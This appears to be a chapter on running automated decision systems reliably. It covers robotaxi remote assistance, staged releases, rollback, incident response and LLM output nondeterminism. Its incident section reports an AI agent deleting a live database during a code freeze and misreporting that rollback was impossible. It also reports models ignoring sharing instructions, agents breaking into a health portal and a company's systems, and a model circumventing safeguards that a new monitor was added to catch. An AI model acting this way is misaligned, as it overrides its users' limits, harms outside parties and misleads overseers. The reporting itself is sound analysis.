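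Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 by October, so the ratio may have changed since.

Companies differ in what they let remote assistants do. Waymo says in its letter that it has never used remote driving, and that its tool for prompting a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph has been used only in training. Tesla lets its assistants drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

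Nobody outside the companies can tell how much the cars depend on remote assistants. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their assistants intervene, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo's letter calls the raw number of requests immaterial to its system's performance and treats the figures as trade secrets. However well the cars drive, the number of requests would still affect how many assistants a company needs.

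### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights on.

Waymo's cars already had a rule for dark traffic lights. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they treat one as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and takes turns, but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in these requests created a backlog, and the slow answers added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service in the area and told the cars to pull over and park.

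Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published an outside expert's speculation that the outage might have cut the cars' wireless connections, or that the cars might have rejected everything the assistants suggested. Waymo's explanation is simpler and fits the staffing figures. If 5% of 3,000 cars request help at the same moment, 70 assistants receive 150 requests, and not every assistant is certified for every kind of request. A small team can serve a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes many of them need it at once.

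Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Its remedy was to send information about an outage to every car so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. One decision for the whole fleet then replaces thousands of nearly identical questions, which saves a lot of time, but an error in that decision affects every junction where the cars apply it.

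### Seventeen reviewers, work for 67

The hypothetical insurer would have the same problem after a flood. If escalations rose from 10% to 40% of claims, or 4,000 a day, it would need 67 reviewers but have only 17.

The 17 reviewers can handle 1,020 claims a day, so the backlog grows by 2,980 a day and reaches 14,900 after five days. When escalations return to 1,000 a day, the team can clear only 20 old claims a day, so the backlog would take 745 working days to clear. With 25 reviewers, the backlog would reach 12,500 and take 25 days to clear. The extra eight reviewers look idle for most of the year, but without them, or some way to borrow staff quickly, a five-day surge causes delays for years.

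It's probably better to reduce the number of separate decisions than to let the reviewers rush or quietly lower the cut-off for automatic payment. Both would add errors, and those from the lower cut-off would go unseen. A manager could approve one procedure for all kitchens in the flooded streets, and the insurer could pay everyone there the €500 advance while the reviewers start with the households in most need. Robotaxi companies can also limit incoming work, which an insurer can't do after a flood. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and can make fewer cars available.

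### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so, and much of the evidence came from outside the company. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report that a Waymo car had passed a bus in Atlanta. NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, lists that one incident and none reported by the manufacturer.

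In Austin, cameras on the school buses recorded the violations. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, mentions 19 documented cases and asks whether the company will stop operating while children are travelling to and from school. The school district had requested this, and a spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

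Waymo finished a software update on 17 November 2025 and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. On the morning of 12 January 2026, one of its cars approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed what followed from video and other records and published its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

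A school bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. A Waymo car with no passengers was the first vehicle to stop. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, who answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant replied, and there was no crash.

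The workflow had handled the edge case correctly until that answer. The car had stopped, which was a safe default, and sent a precise question. The human's answer then turned a correct action into a violation, much as a reviewer can introduce an error by overriding a correct output.

All seven companies assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and the office says this incident casts doubt on that. The assurance is more convincing when the car has its own evidence against the advice. Waymo's letter, for example, describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. A car has much less evidence to check the advice against when it asks a question because it can't tell the answer.

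Markey's office also asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection played a part. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, but this one was in Michigan, and Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres, so neither distance nor an ordinary delay seems a good explanation. Passing traffic may have made the bus look inactive, but that's a guess, and the NTSB had not determined a cause when it published these findings.

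Waymo could reasonably require a second assistant to confirm every "no", since a wrong "no" puts children at risk while a wrong "yes" causes only a short wait. This would double the work on those answers, which is manageable for school buses but might not have been for 7,000 dark traffic lights.

### From one case to a test

A solved edge case is useful for later claims only if someone changes the workflow. For the kroner invoice, the invented insurer could proceed as follows:

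1. **Label the case.** A reviewer records the correct currency and amount and her reason. If colleagues disagree, as they might about a dripping pipe, the case waits until someone settles the criterion.
2. **Look for relatives.** An analyst searches old claims for other foreign invoices, including ones the insurer has already paid, and adds currencies that haven't caused trouble yet.
3. **Write a regression test.** This is a stored input with its expected output, which engineers run on every new version before release. They add some ordinary euro invoices to make sure the fix hasn't broken anything.
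4. **Change the rule.** Until the new reader passes, every invoice from a foreign supplier goes to a reviewer. The rule needs an owner and a review date, or reviewers may still be checking these invoices years after the reader has improved.
5. **Check new cases.** Once the new version is live, an auditor samples foreign invoices that engineers used in neither training nor testing.

Engineers should keep the test invoices out of the training data. Otherwise a model could pass by having memorised them.

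Waymo took some of these steps. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met the Austin district in December to review data collection on the buses' light patterns. The January incident shows why the test must cover the whole workflow. If engineers test only the car's software and supply the right answer to each of its questions, a car that stops and asks will pass. A better test would also show the recorded scene to an assistant. Waymo already trains its assistants partly on recordings of real events, so it could use this one.

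Waymo's update did not end the school bus violations. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) counts 23 in Austin by late January and nine in Atlanta since May 2025. *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (Talk 1370, 2026) describes a further case in Austin on 25 March. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. According to NHTSA, most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

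Waymo says that its cars safely pass through thousands of school-bus encounters a week, that none of the Austin incidents caused a collision, and that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. It also points out that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers would require the number of encounters for each, which isn't public.

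By the 3/n bound, a fix like this takes a long time to confirm. After 3,000 encounters without a violation, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, or several violations a week at thousands of weekly encounters. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Waymo told Reuters it has received no citations since March. That covers many more encounters and is more encouraging, but a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches the violation.

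## Stopping, undoing and learning from failures

Suppose the invented insurer's new document reader handles kroner correctly but introduces a different fault. When its confidence in an amount is low, it reads the invoice again and marks the claim "amount rechecked". The older program that sends letters to policyholders treats any status it doesn't recognise as a refusal, including this one. The fault affects 3% of claims, all of them payable. Only a reviewer is supposed to refuse a claim, so these refusals also bypass the insurer's main safeguard.

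The engineers release the new reader to everyone at nine in the morning and withdraw it at three. If claims arrive evenly around the clock, the insurer decides 2,500 claims in those six hours and wrongly refuses 75 of them, or 12.5 an hour. The insurer could have limited the damage by sending fewer claims to the new version or by stopping it sooner.

### Trying a new version on real claims

Engineers can first run a new version in shadow mode, where it processes real claims alongside the current version but its output has no effect. One day would give the insurer 10,000 comparisons. Shadow mode would probably still miss this fault, because the reader's amounts were right and shadow mode switches off the letters. It is even less useful for agents, because if nobody sends the agent's email to the plumber, the engineers can't see how the agent would handle the reply.

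In a staged release, the new version decides a small share of real claims, and the share grows only if nothing goes wrong. At 1%, the new version would handle 100 claims a day and wrongly refuse about three. The chance that a day's claims include at least one wrong refusal is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. For a fault that affects one claim in 1,000, the chance is only about 10%, so a short first stage mostly catches common faults. The stage also has to last long enough for people to complain.

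Before the release, the team should decide what would make them stop it, since people who have spent months on a new version may find reasons to continue. The criteria could include any refusal without a reviewer's name, or a daily escalation rate above 13% when the normal rate is 10%. A good version would exceed 13% by chance about one day in eight with 100 claims a day, but only about one day in 1,000 with 1,000 claims a day, so the limit has to depend on how many claims the stage handles each day.

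In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that developers must document every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retest the affected parts. That is sound advice, but to follow it, the insurer's engineers would have had to realise that a change to the reader affected the letters.

### Alarms, breakers and limits

Once a version is live, most alarms track a rate. If reviewers normally refuse 200 claims a day, or about eight an hour, the fault would raise this to about 21 an hour. An alarm set at 20 an hour would probably go off within two hours, and would give a false alarm about every three months. An alarm for something that should never happen, such as a refusal without a reviewer's name, is much faster because it goes off at the first case, which would probably come within minutes of the release.

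A circuit breaker cuts off a failing component without waiting for a person. For the document reader, it could work like this:

1. **Count.** In normal operation the breaker is "closed", like an electrical circuit, and claims flow through. It counts failures among the last 100 claims.
2. **Trip.** If more than five fail, the breaker opens and sends new claims elsewhere.
3. **Wait.** The reader receives nothing for ten minutes, which gives an overloaded server time to recover.
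4. **Test.** The breaker sends ten claims through and holds the results. If all ten succeed, it closes. If any fail, it opens again and waits for twice as long.

The breaker can count only failures that software recognises, such as a timeout, an empty field or a refusal without a reviewer's name, so it misses a plausible but wrong amount. The automatic test also suits temporary faults better than bad updates. Even if the breaker tripped on the first wrong refusal, the faulty reader would pass a test of ten claims about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰), and the wrong refusals would resume. So a person should decide when to close the breaker after a fault in a new version.

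Spending and rate limits contain damage even when nobody knows its cause. The insurer could limit its agent to three emails per claim, so that an agent stuck in a loop can't send a plumber 400 emails. It could also cap total automatic payments per hour. That cap would hold up legitimate payments when they increase after a flood, so someone on duty needs to be able to raise it.

When the breaker trips, the insurer needs a fallback. It could use the previous reader, or a simple rule that pays small claims from long-standing customers. Its 17 reviewers could not handle every claim by hand, but the insurer could hold claims for a few hours, since payments don't go out until six the next morning and the restored system can clear the queue.

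### Why a stop button can fail

If an alarm goes to a shared inbox that nobody reads at night, the button is useless until morning. The person who sees the alarm may also lack the authority to act on it. If the engineer on duty is allowed to restart a server but only the head of claims can suspend automatic decisions, the faulty reader keeps running until someone reaches the head of claims. It seems better to let anyone on duty stop the system and to require a senior person to restart it, because a needless one-hour pause delays only about 400 claims. People outside the organisation usually cannot stop the system themselves. The Austin school district, for example, could ask Waymo to suspend its cars but could not force it to.

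Stopping the system also requires another way to process claims. Reviewers who have spent two years correcting fields that software filled in may no longer know how to assess a claim from the original documents, and the old forms may be gone. Bainbridge described this loss of skill, and here it extends to the whole procedure. The insurer could have a few reviewers work without the system for one day each quarter, both to keep them in practice and to measure how many claims they can handle that way.

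Stopping a task partway through can cause a new failure. Suppose a supervisor halts the morning payments after the bank has received 4,000 of 9,000, but before the insurer's record marks any as paid. When the batch restarts, 4,000 people are paid twice. The insurer can make restarting safe, wherever the batch stopped, by giving each payment a unique reference and having the bank reject any reference it has already processed.

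The only thing stopping an agent may be a sentence in a chat. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was running what NDTV describes as a 12-day coding experiment with an agent from the software platform Replit. According to a post by Lemkin that The Stack reproduces, the agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Removing the agent's access to the live database would have enforced the freeze, which an instruction alone could not do.

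The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback, a return to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin later wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) reports instead that he recovered the data manually. Anyone who believed the agent's claim could have given up on data that still existed. An organisation can avoid depending on such claims by regularly restoring a backup to a spare database and timing the process.

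Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was unacceptable and "should never be possible". He announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes a later design in which changes stay in the development database until a developer moves them to the live one. This should prevent the same accident, but a developer can still approve a harmful change without reading it, as with any permission prompt.

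### Finding the 75 claims

At three o'clock the insurer's engineers restore the old reader. New claims are now safe, but 75 policyholders still have refusal letters. If one in five complains, waiting for complaints would correct only 15 of them. To find the rest, the insurer must have recorded the following for every claim:

- when it made the decision, and which versions of the reader, model, rule and letter program it used
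- the original documents and the fields that the reader filled in
- the score, the status and the name of the reviewer, if there was one
- every effect outside the workflow, such as letters, payments and messages to other companies
- anything that has happened since, including calls, appeals and corrections

An analyst starts with the version numbers, which identify every claim that went through the new reader. A search by arrival time would miss the claims that arrived before nine and waited in a queue. Among these 2,500 claims, she finds 125 refusals, of which 50 have a reviewer's name and 75 don't. Without the names, reviewers would have to check all 125, which would take 12.5 hours at six minutes each. The analyst would also have to work out when the fault began if she didn't have the version numbers.

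She should then run all 2,500 claims through the old reader and compare the results. The new reader may also have caused overpayments, which policyholders are unlikely to report.

The list of outside effects shows what else the error has affected. Suppose the insurer reports refusals to a register that other insurers consult. A policyholder could get her money and still pay a higher premium elsewhere because of the refusal. The 75 claims are also in the data for the next retraining, where they would train the model to give payable claims lower scores.

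### Rolling back and making amends

The insurer can roll back a model or program quickly if it has kept the old version. It has to check which parts depend on each other, because the old reader may not work with a rule written for the new one. Rolling back data is harder. If the engineers restored the nine o'clock copy of the database, they would remove the 75 wrong refusals but also 2,425 other decisions and everything policyholders had sent in since, so they have to correct the 75 individually.

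They also can't unsend a letter. For actions like this, the insurer needs a compensating transaction, a new action that offsets the effect of the old one. Here it reopens the claim, pays it, sends a correction, notifies the register and covers any costs the refusal caused, such as interest on a loan for the repairs. The record should keep both the refusal and the correction. If the insurer deleted the refusal, a handler who later took a call about the letter would find no trace of it. Any of these steps can fail, so the record also has to show which ones are complete.

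Compensation has limits. If the policyholder cancelled her repairs after the refusal and mould spread through the kitchen, money will only partly make up for it. Disclosed information is even harder to take back. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that published a result in a public programming contest despite instructions to share it only internally. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

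A short delay can make an action reversible. If the insurer had sent refusal letters with the next morning's payments, the engineers could have cancelled all 75 at three o'clock. Policyholders whose claims were correctly refused would have waited a few hours longer.

### Eighty-three days

People can protect themselves from the consequences of a failure only if they know about it. An incident in Australia shows how long that can take. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in parliament:

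| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team notices the email | 84 |

OpenAI found the incident only because it reviewed old training and evaluation runs after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a US technology company. It could do this because it had kept the records. The Australian side had not noticed the access either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

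The 29 days between discovery and notice are harder to defend. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking first can prevent false alarms, but here it did not produce a reliable account. The email of 10 September said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. The company's later statement, much of which appears in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the items the model retrieved. Both accounts say OpenAI found no access to patient records.

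The choice of address added to the delay. OpenAI emailed a mailbox meant for security tips from the public. The agency checked it once a day, and nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. A phone call to a named person would probably have been faster, though the agency could also have checked its mailbox more often.

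In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the incident and the response. At a parliamentary hearing in October, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He also acknowledged that the breaches should not have happened, The News International reports in *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* (2026). OpenAI had been free to decide whether to give notice, but Australia now plans to make it mandatory, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

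The insurer could send a first notice the same afternoon: "We may have refused your claim by mistake. Please don't cancel any repairs. We will confirm by Thursday." If it goes to all 125 people whose claims were refused, it will give 50 of them false hope. An accurate record helps the insurer avoid this and send the notice sooner.

### Starting again

OpenAI stopped and restarted another model that year in a more orderly way. It had given some staff access to the model, which was designed to work alone for very long periods, but paused access after seeing unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured.

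Before restoring access, OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session so that the user can examine what happened and decide whether to continue. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported on 20 July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

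This is OpenAI's own account, and it gives no counts. The replays covered failures the company already knew about, so they provide little evidence about new ones. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model won't necessarily repeat the same action in a replay, so a replay in which nothing goes wrong may not show that the safeguards worked. The severity ratings seem lenient. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have ended every process the model was permitted to end on that machine, but did no harm because it timed out.

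Still, OpenAI's order of steps is worth copying. It limited access first, paused when it saw a problem, tested the fix against the original failures and then restored access gradually. The insurer skipped the first step and released its reader to everyone at once.

### Reviewing what happened

After an incident, many software companies hold a blameless review, in which they assume that people acted reasonably given what they knew and ask why an ordinary mistake could do so much harm. If the insurer punishes the engineer who skipped the staged release because the change looked small, other engineers will have a reason to hide their mistakes, and the letter program will still treat every unknown status as a refusal.

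The team reviewing the 75 refusals should ask why the program had that default, why the release tool allowed anyone to skip a stage, and why complaints took hours to reach the engineers. Each answer should lead to a change with an owner and a deadline. In this case, one change should be to make the program send unknown statuses to a reviewer. Blameless reviews can become an excuse if nobody checks that the changes are made. Managers who repeatedly refuse to pay for them should be accountable for the next failure.

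An incident database collects such reviews so that people can find patterns across them. It should include near misses, like the command that timed out, because luck may be the only difference between a near miss and a disaster. Public collections can help an organisation think of failures it hasn't had yet, but they can't show how common those failures are. Pan and colleagues classify the causes of published incidents but don't calculate rates, because the reports rarely include how much the systems were used. Five incidents would be alarming in 1,000 agent tasks, but perhaps not in ten million. Pan and colleagues recommend that registries also publish measures of use, such as hours of work or numbers of tool calls.

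Organisations also track how long they take to detect a failure and to recover from it. Suppose the insurer's engineers learn of the wrong refusals five hours after the failure begins, withdraw the reader an hour later and correct the last claim two days after that. For the policyholders, recovery takes two days, but a company that considers recovery complete once its software works again would report six hours.

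Average detection times can also make a company look faster if it never searches for past failures. When OpenAI searched its old records, it added a detection time of up to 54 days to its statistics. The insurer should therefore record how it found each failure as well as how long that took. If most reports come from policyholders, its own alarms are missing too many failures.

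## Why the same input can give different outputs

The invented insurer had to rerun 2,500 claims through its old document reader and look for differences to find the ones that the faulty reader had damaged. This works well only if the old reader always gives the same output for the same claim. If it is a language model that randomly changes its answer on 1% of claims, the rerun will show about 25 differences unrelated to the fault, and reviewers will have to check them all.

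Commercial services often give different outputs for the same input. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested 14 deployments (a deployment is a model reached through a particular provider or cloud platform), including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each of the 70 prompts asked whether documents about a blood glucose meter met a regulatory requirement. Suzuki sent every prompt to each deployment five times a day on two days, with the least random settings that each service accepted. All 14 deployments varied their text on some prompts, and 12 changed at least one verdict, for example from "Satisfied" to "Not satisfied". Suzuki works for a company that sells a deterministic system for the same task, so an independent repeat would be useful.

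### Deliberate randomness and hidden context

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature, and samples a token from them. Suppose the insurer's reader gives "flood" 60% and "burst pipe" 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the split becomes 69% to 31%, and as the temperature approaches 0, the probability of "flood" approaches 100%. Always picking the most likely token is called greedy decoding.

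At higher temperatures, the choice of the next token depends on a pseudo-random number. The software generates these numbers from a starting value called the seed. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the model makes the same choices again.

Users can't always control these settings. Eight of Suzuki's deployments rejected a temperature of 0. Google's four accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes similar documentation for DeepSeek's reasoning model, in which setting the temperature "will not trigger an error but will also have no effect". If a user doesn't set the temperature, the provider's default applies. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) recommends always setting and documenting the temperature, because defaults differ between providers and may change.

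The input can differ without the user noticing, because the software around a model often adds text that the user doesn't see, such as today's date or a policy clause from a database. If the insurer reruns a March claim in June, the new date could reasonably change the model's answer about whether the policyholder reported the damage within 30 days. Retrieval can also return different results from the same documents. When Suzuki rebuilt a search index from identical data with the default settings of Elasticsearch, a widely used search program, 3 of 33 queries gave different results. The insurer therefore needs to store the whole prompt, including any text the software added.

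Even with an identical prompt and greedy decoding, the output can still change because of the way computers add numbers.

### Rounding depends on the order

Computers store most numbers in a model with a fixed number of significant digits. If there are three, adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which the computer rounds to 1230. Adding another 4 gives 1230 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240. Rounded addition is therefore not associative, meaning that the result can depend on how the numbers are grouped.

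Real formats have the same problem. BF16, a 16-bit format common for language models, keeps between two and three significant decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers together and then adding 1 gives about 1.008, but adding them to 1 one at a time gives exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits, both orders give the same result for these numbers.

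### One word changes the rest

Differences this small usually don't change the output, because the most likely token is well ahead of the others. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues report the probabilities at the point where two greedy runs of the same question diverged. In one run, "know" had 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%.

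The model then chooses every later token based on the one it has just written. If the insurer's reader has written "Water came in through the", the next word might be "door" in one run and "ceiling" in another, and the rest of the summary will describe either a flood or a leak.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how soon answers to the same input diverge. They ran 350 requests through a small Llama model twice, first one at a time and then on a server handling several requests at once. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most differed again almost immediately.

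However, outputs with different wording often reach the same conclusion. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model 1,319 maths problems at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so the changes would barely affect a benchmark score. Changes like those 33 would still matter to an insurer, because each could affect somebody's claim.

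### How other people's requests get in

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the way a GPU (the kind of processor that runs most large models) runs many calculations in parallel. If it added the results in the order they finished, the sum could differ each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quotes this explanation and argues that it is incomplete. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same bits every time. The forward pass, which calculates the next token's probabilities from the prompt, normally contains no step whose result depends on which part finishes first.

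The analysis identifies a different route from a busy server to a changed answer:

1. To save time, the server processes several users' requests together in a batch.
2. The size of the batch depends on how many people are using the service at that moment.
3. The GPU's programs, called kernels, divide up the work differently for different batch sizes.
4. A different division means a different order of addition, and therefore different rounding.

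*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the third step with a kernel that adds rows of four numbers on two processor cores. Suppose one row is 1230, 0, 4, 4, again with three significant digits. If it is the only row, the kernel gives half to each core and combines the results to get (1230 + 0) + (4 + 4) = 1240. If the batch has four rows, there is enough work to give each core whole rows, so a single core adds the numbers from left to right and gets 1230.

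No information passes between users' requests. An identical batch would give identical results, so the server's operator can truthfully call the forward pass deterministic. But the insurer can't see or choose the other requests in its batch, so the output looks random to the insurer. Thinking Machines Lab points out that servers with other kinds of processor have the same problem.

### Keeping the order fixed

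Batch invariance means a request's result doesn't depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines Lab had to fix the order of addition in three operations to achieve this.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents each token, which requires adding up their squares. To keep the result from varying with batch size, one core can do the whole sum for a token, however small the batch. This may leave some cores idle, but small batches finish quickly anyway.

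Matrix multiplication consists of many long sums. Standard kernels split these sums across cores when the batch is small, and they may switch to different hardware instructions. Using one configuration for every batch size prevents these changes, but it reduced speed by about 20% in Thinking Machines Lab's test. Gond and colleagues measured a 63% loss with the same kind of kernel on their hardware.

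Attention, the operation through which a model draws on earlier tokens, is the hardest of the three. The server keeps its results for earlier tokens in a cache, and some kernels add up the cached and new tokens separately, so the grouping depends on how many tokens are already in the cache. Storing the new tokens in the cache before the calculation solves this. Long texts also need to be split across cores to run fast, and standard kernels choose the number of pieces according to spare capacity. Setting the size of each piece instead keeps the boundaries from moving. With a size of 256, for example, a text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

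Thinking Machines Lab tested the fixes on Qwen3-235B, a large model that anyone can download. Without them, it sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were the same.

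A separate speed test used a much smaller model on one GPU. Generating 1,000 short completions took 26 seconds with the standard kernels, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with a later version that had an improved attention kernel.

Suzuki's study includes a similar comparison on one server, with eight senders making requests at once and only the batch invariance setting changed. When it was on, all 350 outputs matched those from requests sent one at a time. When it was off, the text varied on 58 of 70 prompts and the verdict varied on five. This is good evidence about that server, but it doesn't explain why the commercial deployments varied, since an outside customer can't see how those deployments run.

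### Precision and hardware

Other conditions besides batch size can affect rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., NeurIPS 2025) tested four models with greedy decoding in three number formats, each under 12 configurations: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. FP16 is a 16-bit format somewhat more precise than BF16. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, across the 12 configurations on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems.

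| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models reason at length before answering, so a small difference has more chances to change a token. In BF16, the lengths of their answers to the same problem had an average standard deviation of over 9,000 tokens.

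The paper's abstract describes these results as "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a difference of 9,000 tokens. These figures are standard deviations, so the gap between two particular configurations can be larger. But each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is less than three problems. On a set of 500 maths problems, the standard deviation for the same model was 1.04 points. A team that compares two models on 30 questions could easily mistake the effect of a different server for an improvement in the model.

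FP32 nearly eliminated the differences. On the set of 500 problems, over 90% of the first model's answers diverged at some point when it ran in BF16, but only 2.2% did in FP32. The paper estimates that FP32 doubles both memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast. This method stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%. Yuan and colleagues also recommend that researchers with enough computing power sample several times and report the average with error bars.

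Higher precision makes flips rare across many kinds of change, including a switch to a different GPU. Batch invariance eliminates flips caused by other users' requests, but only while everything else stays the same.

### What deterministic serving costs

Since then, vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, has added batch invariance as an option that engineers can turn on with one setting. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the mode is still in beta. It runs on recent Nvidia GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware, and the developers have verified it on certain models. It also works with sampling if the request includes a seed.

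Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. Suzuki's test took 18% longer with vLLM's mode on. Zhao and colleagues found that the mode cut the number of tokens generated per second by up to 74%. In Xin and colleagues' tests, the mode took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, and the equivalent mode in SGLang, a similar program, took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long. The highest figures seem to come from overloaded servers, where requests waited in a growing queue. But the slowdown was often severe even at loads the servers could handle, so an organisation needs to measure it on its own workload.

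A request that needs a deterministic answer can slow down every other request in its batch. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang, which generated 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and throughput fell to about 415 tokens per second.

Several 2026 systems try to reduce the cost:

- LLM-42, from Gond and colleagues, generates tokens the fast way and then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the system discards it and everything after it. Only the requests that need determinism go through this check.
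- CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, reads each prompt alone and then fills every batch up to the same size with dummy entries. It achieved 15% to 324% more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It suits busy servers, since on a quiet one most of the work goes into the dummy entries.
- Detent, from Xin and colleagues, keeps the fast kernels but stops the batch from influencing which kernel the server uses. After tuning for each workload, it took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings.

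All three sets of results come from the systems' own designers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, also claims batch-invariant kernels with "minimal performance overhead". If others confirm such figures, overhead will soon be a weak argument against deterministic serving, at least for organisations that run their own models.

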